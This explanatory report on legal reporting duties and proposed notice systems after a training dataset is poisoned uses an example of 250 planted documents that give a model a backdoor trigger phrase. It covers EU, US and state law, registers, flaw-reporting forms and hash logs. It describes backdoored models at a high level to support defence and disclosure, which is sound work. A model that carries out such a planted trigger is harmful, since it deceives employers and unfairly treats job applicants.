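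The exemption doesn't cover even open-source models if they are general-purpose, meaning they can do a wide range of tasks. The American company would therefore need an agreement with the French firm. In July 2026 the EU strengthened these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* describes the change as extending cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and making breaches punishable. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

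The Omnibus also clarified that when somebody turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". A backdoor the original provider knows about is clearly a failure mode. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

None of this helps in December 2026, because the same regulation postponed Article 25. That article will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also postponed Article 20, which would be more useful to the employers. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately and inform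 distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. The Act's requirements include protection against data poisoning, where appropriate.

### What model developers must disclose now

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which already applies to general-purpose models, requires two documents that could help after a poisoning. The developer must give companies that build on its model up-to-date information about the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

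A developer would find it hard to justify leaving a known backdoor out of the first document. But the developer only has to keep the document current and make it available, and the French firm might not read it again for a year. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide it unless the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

They do have to publish the training summary. This could help the non-profit find developers to warn, since the official template has a place for the names of large public datasets. The template allows a more general description of smaller ones, so the non-profit might find nothing if its ten million documents were a small part of the training data.

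### When a poisoned model causes harm

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to their supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the deadline as "without undue delay". The Commission's report template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

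The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier retraining example would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴, so its developer could face the $12 million bill without having to report anything under Article 55.

Providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, within 15 days of learning of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

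Discovering poisoned data does not start these deadlines, because a serious incident requires harm, which the Act defines as death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. An applicant getting a job interview by using the trigger phrase probably isn't a serious incident, but it probably would be one if the planted documents made the software reject Muslim applicants, because EU law prohibits religious discrimination in employment.

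After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Fine-tuning a model to remove a backdoor could affect that search, so the provider should keep an unchanged copy of the model and tell the authorities before starting.

Article 73 probably has no practical effect yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The Omnibus didn't change that date, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Read literally, Article 73 therefore covers no systems until December 2027. A regulator might disagree, since legislators could have postponed Article 73 as well and chose not to.

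Even after that date, the Act will exempt most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. This could discourage repairs. If replacing a poisoned model counts as a significant change, the replacement would bring the French firm's old software under the whole Act. The Commission could prevent this by making clear that replacing a model for security reasons doesn't count.

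The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one purpose of these reports as an "early warning system" for the authorities. That could work if several companies reported strange behaviour and a regulator noticed that they had all used the same dataset. But Article 73 doesn't require companies to send their reports to each other or to the dataset's maintainer.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers AI medical devices only for infringements of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report injuries under medical-device law. That law also requires a manufacturer that corrects a dangerous device to send its users a safety notice. A hospital using a diagnostic tool trained on poisoned data would therefore be more likely to hear about the fault than an employer using recruitment software.

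### Is a dataset a product or component under the Cyber Resilience Act?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning software, hardware and their components. Unlike the AI Act's incident rules, it can require a report before anyone suffers serious harm.

There is a strong case that a dataset isn't a product under the Act. The Act defines software as computer code, and a collection of documents isn't code. The Act also applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and the non-profit gives its dataset away.

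On the other hand, some datasets come with a small program for loading them, and that program is software. More importantly, a model gets its behaviour from training data much as a program gets its from source code, so a flaw in either can become a flaw in the product. The AI Act's preamble also mentions data poisoning among the risks that manufacturers of high-risk AI products should consider when they assess security under the Cyber Resilience Act.

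The second argument is stronger for the finished product than for the dataset. Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* gives the Act's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". The backdoor fits this definition, and the model is part of the recruitment software. The French firm therefore probably has duties under the Act, but the non-profit probably doesn't.

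The firm's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If the firm discovers at noon on 14 December that applicants have been using the trigger phrase, it must send the warning by noon on 15 December and the notification by noon on 17 December. If fixing the model requires retraining it, the final report might not be due for months.

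These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, what they can do about it. The French firm would therefore notify the employers. It could tell them to have a person check every recommendation, without revealing the trigger phrase to more applicants.

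The firm might have to report the poisoning even before anyone uses the trigger. Article 14 also covers severe security incidents, including those that could lead to malicious code running in a product or on a user's computer. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's program, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, could well qualify. The recruitment backdoor is a weaker case because it only changes a recommendation, although the Act also covers incidents that could damage the integrity of important data or functions. Manufacturers have one month to submit the final report on a severe incident.

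From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if the component is open-source. This rule is in Article 13, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter II*, its copy of the relevant articles.

Who is warned in this case depends largely on whether the dataset counts as a component. If only the model does, the French firm must tell the American company, and the warning may stop there. If the dataset does too, the firm must also tell the non-profit, which could then warn everyone else. That is a good reason to interpret "component" broadly, but the Act's definition covers only software and hardware, so a court might reject that interpretation.

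A broad interpretation would also burden the non-profit. The Act has a category for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use, "open-source software stewards". If a dataset counted as software, its maintainer might become a steward and have to report some exploited vulnerabilities. The Act does not allow fines against stewards, so the burden would be lighter than a company's.

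Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a host that removes a dataset because it is illegal or breaks the site's rules must give the uploader a clear statement of reasons. Kaggle already does roughly what this law requires. The host doesn't have to explain the removal to people who have already downloaded the dataset.

### Reporting duties in the United States

No general federal law requires anyone to report a poisoned dataset. The strictest federal duty for a host is in section 2258A of the federal criminal code, which requires an online service provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first offence. The law doesn't require providers to search for CSAM or to warn people who have downloaded it.

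In the example, the American host has nothing to report, because neither fault involves CSAM. If the dataset did contain such images, the duty to report would fall on the host and probably not on a laboratory that found them on its own disks. The laboratory would still have a serious legal problem, because the federal defence to a possession charge requires that a person had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. Someone who had downloaded all of NudeNet would have far too many images to use that defence.

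All 50 US states have laws on data breaches. California's applies to anyone who does business in the state and holds certain kinds of personal information, including names linked to medical information. If an unauthorised person acquires the information, the business must notify affected Californians within 30 days of discovering the breach. If it must notify more than 500 Californians, it must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. A company that stores the data for somebody else must tell the owner immediately, much like a processor under the GDPR.

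If the non-profit does business in California and some of the patients live there, it might have until 6 January 2027 to notify them. The people who downloaded the letters had no permission from the patients or the hospital, though the non-profit could argue that nobody broke in. California's law doesn't apply to the planted documents, because the attacker added text and acquired nothing.

Two state laws cover incidents involving the largest AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including fine-tuning. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers with more than $500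 million in annual revenue have further duties under SB 53, and only they face its civil penalties.

The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 16 times as much training to reach California's threshold. Even for models above the threshold, most poisonings would not count as critical safety incidents. The definition includes unauthorised changes to a model's weights (its parameters), but only if they result in death or injury. A developer could also argue that the changes were authorised, because it made them itself by training on the planted documents. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

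New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law, including its revenue threshold, closer to California's. Summaries from 2025 may be out of date as a result. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws now define catastrophic risk the same way.

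A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Members of the public can submit them too, so the researcher in the example could report the poisoning if it caused a critical safety incident. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to name the training data. A regulator could therefore receive reports from three developers without learning that they had all used the same dataset.

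New York's office may also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. California keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised annual totals, so the reports won't work as warnings to other developers.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept photographs after promising to delete them. The company had also combined faces from users' photographs with public datasets to train its face-recognition models.

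The order required Everalbum to delete the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts. It also gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' photographs, including any trained mostly on faces from public datasets.

The Everalbum order didn't require the company to warn other developers, but the FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid came closer. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The settlement required it to delete its images and the algorithms developed from them, and to instruct third parties to do the same. The FTC could put a similar condition in an order about a compromised dataset, requiring a company to tell its customers to stop using a model.

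These orders are a poor substitute for prompt notice. The FTC acted against Everalbum more than a year after the conduct ended. It also needs evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice, and a company that unknowingly trained on poisoned data may not have deceived anyone. The case would be much stronger if the company learned of the backdoor and kept advertising its model as secure. The FTC also has little power over genuine charities, so it probably couldn't act against a non-profit that maintains a dataset.

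European authorities can order a controller to erase personal data and to notify those who received it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, advised that they could also order a developer to delete a model it had trained unlawfully on personal data. The GDPR doesn't mention AI models, so this is the board's interpretation. In the example, the hospital letters make up only 0.03% of the documents, so an authority would probably consider milder measures first, such as testing whether the model can reproduce the letters.

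### Each duty applied to the example

None of these laws clearly requires the non-profit to disclose the backdoor to the American company, the French firm or anyone else with a copy of the dataset. The table's last column concerns the 250 planted documents, not the hospital letters.

| Law | Trigger | Who must notify | Recipient | Deadline | Is the poisoned dataset covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
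| GDPR Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible | Only if a security breach altered or exposed personal data |
| GDPR Article 34 | Breach with a high risk to people | Controller | People affected | Without undue delay | Only if a security breach altered or exposed personal data |
| GDPR Article 17(2) | Request to erase published personal data | Controller | Others using the data | None fixed | No, unless the documents contain personal data |
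| GDPR Article 19 | Correction or erasure of personal data | Controller | Each recipient, unless impossible or disproportionate | None fixed | No, unless the documents contain personal data |
| AI Act Article 20 | High-risk system that breaks the Act's requirements | Provider of the system | Distributors and organisations using it | Immediately, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but systems trained on it may be |
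| AI Act Article 25 | Supply of a model or component for a high-risk system | Supplier | Provider of the system | Set by agreement, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, if the licence is open-source |
| AI Act Article 53 | Release of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Companies building on it, and the public | Companies' information must stay up to date | No duty to send a warning |
| AI Act Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Model developer | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Only after serious harm |
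| AI Act Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in some cases | Only after serious harm, and probably not before December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act Article 13 | Vulnerability in a component | Product manufacturer | Component's maker or maintainer | None fixed, from 11 December 2027 | Unclear, because a dataset may not be a component |
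| Cyber Resilience Act Article 14 | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Product manufacturer | National cybersecurity team, ENISA and affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Probably not, but products built on it may be |
| US federal CSAM law | Knowledge of apparent CSAM | Online service provider | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | No |
| California breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of personal information | Business that owns the data | Affected residents, and sometimes the attorney general | 30 days for residents | No |
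| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer above 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death may be imminent | Only after severe harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Developer of the largest models | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Only after severe harm |
| FTC orders | Unfair or deceptive practice | Company named in the order | Whoever the order specifies | Set by the order | No general duty to notify |

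## Proposals for a shared system of notice

No law clearly requires the maintainer of a poisoned dataset to warn everyone who has a copy, so for now such warnings are voluntary. Researchers' proposals for organising them include a standard notice kept in a public register, a service that passes one report to many developers, and records that let developers check whether they used the poisoned files.

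### A standard report and a central register

Luccioni and colleagues, who had studied withdrawals such as that of Tiny Images, proposed that anyone who withdraws a dataset should publish a report with six parts:

1. The reasons for the withdrawal.
2. A plan for carrying it out and limiting the harm.
3. A way to appeal against the decision.
4. A timeline.
5. A protocol for what happens to the data afterwards.
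6. A publication check, so that new papers don't rely on the withdrawn data.

The dataset would have a permanent identifier, which stays the same even if its web page moves or disappears. A central register would keep the report where anyone could find it.

FaceFeels is an invented dataset used as an example in the report. The laboratory that made it withdraws the data, emails everyone who applied for it, and asks other hosts to post a notice. The email reaches the original users, and the notices can reach people who found a copy elsewhere, but only if the laboratory knows which other sites have copies. Someone who trained a model on a derivative dataset would probably see neither message unless the derivative's maker passed one on.

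The appeal would be especially useful after a report of poisoning, because without an appeal somebody could harm a competitor by falsely reporting planted documents in a dataset the competitor's models depend on.

Luccioni and colleagues pointed to Papers With Code, a website that linked research papers to their code, results and datasets, as a partial version of the register. Meta shut it down in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a site intended to replace it. The old address now leads to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face. The data is still public, according to Coursera, but a register is of little use if nobody updates it. Niels, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and compile leaderboards. Leaderboards rank models by score, so somebody would still have to add dataset withdrawals.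 A permanent register would need its own funding and a second institution with a full copy in case the first stopped maintaining it.

### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences have partly adopted the publication check. Some papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal appeared at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, according to Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. In November 2021 the conference added advice on withdrawn datasets to its *Reviewer Guidelines*.

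*About Datasets*, Kellenberger's help page for authors and reviewers, names DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M as examples of data that papers should generally avoid. Naming DukeMTMC-ReID was sensible, because most later users of the Duke footage got it through that derivative. Authors who think they need such a dataset have to explain why in detail. Reviewers are not allowed to demand a comparison on withdrawn data. This rule should help people like the student who felt "stuck" with DukeMTMC.

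NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to check with a dataset's creators that it is still available. If the creators have taken it down, authors may use it only to audit or criticise it. If authors break the conference's ethics code, NeurIPS may revoke their paper's publication and may inform their employers. It also keeps a list of withdrawn and obsolete datasets, which is close to what Luccioni and colleagues wanted. But a company that trains a model without submitting a paper has no reason to read a conference's list. Also, if 500 papers a year use a dataset, its maintainer could get 500 emails asking whether it is still available, which one entry in a register would answer.

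Other checks are weaker. CVPR asks authors to say which version of a dataset they used, which would help after a poisoning. However, it only encourages them to find out how someone else's dataset was collected, and it tells reviewers not to penalise a paper that leaves this out.

### One poisoned dataset with ten derivatives

An invented case makes the other designs easier to compare. A researcher finds 250 planted documents in a dataset of ten million. The dataset has ten derivatives, each containing some of the planted documents. Six derivatives name the original as their source. Five keep the original's documents word for word, and the other five trim or reformat them. Three both name the original and keep its exact text. One hundred developers have each trained a model, 20 on the original and eight on each derivative.

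With only the six-part report, the maintainer could email the 20 developers who used the original, if it had their addresses. The other 80 would have to find the register themselves or hear from the makers of the derivatives.

### Sending one report to many developers

A person who finds a flaw that affects several AI models usually has to report it to each developer separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. It also found little evidence that developers told competitors about flaws their models might share.

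FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting flaws, built after consultation with 49 experts at 32 organisations. It starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (CSAM). People reporting CSAM are directed to the proper authorities instead of sending the material through the system. Everyone else fills in at least six fields and chooses who should get the report. If the report names a model, the system adds that model's developer to the recipients, along with relevant security teams and incident databases.

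The researcher who found the 250 documents could use this form to alert several large companies in a few minutes. But FLARE-AI identifies recipients by model name, and the researcher has only the name of a dataset. Jewitt and colleagues could link about 26% of the models they collected to a training dataset. At that rate, the researcher could identify only about 26 of the 100 developers, and some of them may be too small to have a reporting channel. Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread through shared training data, which they leave to future work.

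*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a variation that would suit datasets better. A coordination centre tags each report, and organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, might subscribe to the tag for its Llama 3.3 model. If each dataset also had a tag, developers could subscribe to the tags for the data they had used without publicly announcing that they had used it. Developers who used any of the four derivatives that don't name their source still wouldn't know to subscribe to the original's tag.

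Developers may also reject a report. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel for such disputes. Under this scheme, the developer first publishes a statement of what the model should and shouldn't do. Anyone can then submit an input and an output that violates the statement. If the developer rejects the report, the sender can appeal to the panel, which can examine evidence the developer wants to keep confidential. The system saves the examples from accepted reports and retests them on later versions of the model.

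Those repeated tests would help after a poisoning, because retraining on incompletely cleaned data can bring the backdoor back. But the scheme needs an example of a model misbehaving, and the researcher may have found the documents before anyone has tested a model. A dataset's maintainer could avoid this problem by publishing a similar statement about what the dataset should contain. The planted documents would then violate the statement whether or not they had affected a model.

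*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that a neutral body give each confirmed hazard a number, as the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) already does for software flaws. A developer who used three of the ten derivatives might get three differently worded warnings, and a shared number would show that they all concerned the same 250 documents. However, the body would assign the number only after the reporter and the model's provider had established that the hazard was real. For a dataset, it would be better to issue a provisional number immediately and cancel it if the report turned out to be wrong.

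### Lists of the datasets behind a model

Developers could also search their own records instead of waiting for a message. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing a program's components, so that a company can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. Both formats can also describe models and datasets. In SPDX, for example, a model's entry can link to each dataset its developer trained it on. If the entry for a derived dataset also links to its source, software can follow these links from the model back to the original dataset.

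After the poisoning, the maintainer would publish the dataset's identifier and the affected versions, and each developer's program would search for them. If everyone kept complete lists, 68 of the 100 developers would learn that they were exposed: the 20 who used the original and the 48 who used the six derivatives that name it. The maintainer wouldn't need to know who they were. The other 32 would find no match and might wrongly conclude that their models were safe.

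Better records of derivatives would reduce that number. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the origins of datasets published at the conference are often unclear. For its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS requires a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format, with a required field for the addresses of any source datasets. Reviewers will flag submissions that leave out this part, according to Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. The rule applies only to new submissions, but it shows that a conference can demand this information while authors still have a reason to supply it.

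The description could also carry a warning. NeurIPS requires a field for a dataset's limitations, including uses that its creators advise against. A maintainer could put the notice there, although a separate field with fixed choices such as "current", "corrected" or "withdrawn" would be easier to process automatically. Either way, developers would need to fetch the latest description, because the copy they saved with the data wouldn't change.

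Companies that buy models can ask their suppliers for these lists. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) explains that encryption and access controls don't deal adequately with poisoning. He advises organisations to "Know Your Supplier", meaning they should check that the companies they depend on take suitable precautions. A contract could make this more useful by requiring the supplier to keep a list of its datasets and pass on any warning about them. The certificate that the NSA's 2025 guidance recommends, which covers only known compromised data, would also be more useful if suppliers had to check their lists against a public register before signing it.

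### Signed hashes and public logs

If the maintainer publishes a hash of each of the 250 planted documents, developers can compare these with the hashes of their own files to see which of the documents they used, which a list of datasets can't show. In the example, this would work for the 20 developers who used the original dataset and the 40 who used the five derivatives with unchanged text. The other 40 would find no matches, because trimming or reformatting a document changes its hash.

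Hashes and dataset lists therefore work best together. Eight of the ten derivatives either name their source or keep the exact text, so using both methods would alert 84 developers. The remaining 16 used the two derivatives that do neither. Those developers could find the planted documents by searching for the trigger phrase, but only if someone gave it to them.

The maintainer should also sign the list of hashes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It prevents an attacker from using a false warning to pass off poisoned files as corrected ones. It doesn't show that the data is clean, since a maintainer who hasn't noticed the planted documents will sign their hashes too.

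A public log is a record that people can add to but not alter without being noticed. Web browsers already use such logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates. The NSA's guidance recommends a similar record of changes to data. A maintainer could use it to find out when the planted documents were added, and so which releases contain them.

Developers could use a public log to prove what was in their training data without publishing it all. Before training, a developer computes a hash of every document, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The developer repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left, and puts it in the log. Changing any document would change the root.

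To prove later that a document was included, the developer reveals the hashes it was paired with at each stage. Anyone can combine them with the document's own hash and check that the result matches the root in the log. For *n* documents, a proof takes about log₂ *n* hashes, so a dataset of ten million documents needs 24, which total 768 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Proving that a document was absent takes a little more preparation. The developer sorts the documents' hashes numerically before pairing them. To show that a planted document isn't there, the developer reveals the two neighbouring hashes it would have appeared between. An auditor has to check once that the list is in order.

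A proof that the planted documents are absent from a developer's list of training documents could reassure a hospital whose supplier won't disclose its training data. But the proof covers only the list, so it would still be valid if the developer had also trained on unlisted files. It would also miss cropped or reworded copies of the planted documents.

### What emails about retracted papers achieved

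All these designs assume that people will change what they do once they hear of a fault. The largest test of this used retracted papers. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. In January and February 2024, they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in the first group, and none about the second. They counted new citations for a year from May 2024, leaving a gap so that papers already in press wouldn't affect the results.

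The emails made no significant difference. The estimated effect on the citation rate was −0.007, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.055 to 0.041. Yet many of the recipients had needed the information. Of the 15,667 people who answered a question about it, 80.6% had not known of the retractions. (They may not be typical, since their answers amount to only about 6% of the emails.)

One explanation is that the emails went to people who had already cited the articles and might never have cited them again. New citations could also come from people who got no email. Emails about a dataset could do more good, because the recipients still have the files and may train on them again. But they wouldn't stop new users from downloading a copy, so every page that offers the dataset would need a notice too.

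The timing of a notice may also matter. In the study of clinical trials where retractions and warnings made little difference to citations, the researchers had reported 172 suspicious papers to journals in 2019, according to The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers*. They told Retraction Watch they weren't surprised by the result, because the notices had come years after publication. Citations of the trials peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, with or without a notice.

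An automatic warning can reach people just as they are about to use something. Some reference managers now flag retracted papers, and DeVito and colleagues suggest that this may already be reducing citations, although their trial didn't measure it. If so, citations would have fallen in both groups, leaving less for the emails to achieve. The equivalent for datasets would be a training program that checks the register before it loads any files. Unlike a reference manager, it could block an affected version until the developer had read the notice.

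### Public notice or staged notice

Supporters of immediate public notice argue that nobody can list all the users of an open dataset. In the example, the maintainer could write privately to the dataset's known downloaders and to the makers of the six derivatives that name it as a source, but the 32 developers who used the other four would carry on training. A public notice would also allow anyone who recognised a planted document in one of those four derivatives to tell its maker, who may not have known where all the data came from.

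Supporters of staged notice worry that publicity will help people misuse the fault. Cattell and colleagues describe a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and told OpenAI 90 days before they told the public. The delay made sense because OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself and could change it for everyone. No one can do that for 100 models with different owners, so a private warning would have to go to many people, any of whom could leak it.

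The two sides also have conflicting interests over what to publish. Withholding the trigger phrase protects models already in use, but the 40 developers whose copies contain altered text need the phrase, or some other part of the planted text, to clean their data before training the next model.

A register could support either approach. During a private period, it could show only a reserved number, as the CVE system does for software flaws whose details are still secret. The maintainer could also put a hash of the full report in a public log on the first day. The hash would reveal nothing about the trigger if the report included random text to prevent guessing. When the report came out, anyone could check that the maintainer hadn't rewritten it and see how long the private period had lasted.

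Staged notice makes little sense if the flaw is already public. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the 12 systems collected this information. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports. A register has to store them, but it could omit the trigger until the maintainer is ready to publish it.

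### Liability, unpaid work and secret training data

A maintainer may reasonably fear that a notice will become evidence in a lawsuit, especially if they are an individual who can't afford a lawyer. The notice can state what happened without accepting blame, as the European Commission's incident template does. Silence also carries a legal risk, because somebody harmed by a poisoned model could later show that the maintainer had known. Longpre and colleagues call for safe harbours, legal protections for researchers who report flaws in good faith. Legislators could extend these to maintainers who give prompt and accurate notice, without protecting anyone who planted or ignored the poisoned documents.

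Unpaid maintainers may also lack the time to write a six-part report, answer appeals and trace ten derivatives. Hosts can take over some of this work. Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, another data-sharing site, already generate the basic part of the Croissant description automatically. They could also fill in the dataset's identifier, versions and dates, and notify the makers of derivatives that name it. Paid staff at the register or a security organisation would still need to judge whether the documents are poisoned, because a volunteer may have stopped maintaining the dataset years ago.

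Developers have reasons to keep lists of their training data secret, since publishing them could help competitors copy a model and help authors and publishers sue. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for allegedly training on its articles without permission. But developers can keep a list private, check it against the register and tell customers only the result. Software companies can already do this with a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which they use to state whether a known flaw affects a product. Customers would have to trust the answer or ask for a proof based on a public log. Developers could provide an answer or a proof only if they had kept a list.
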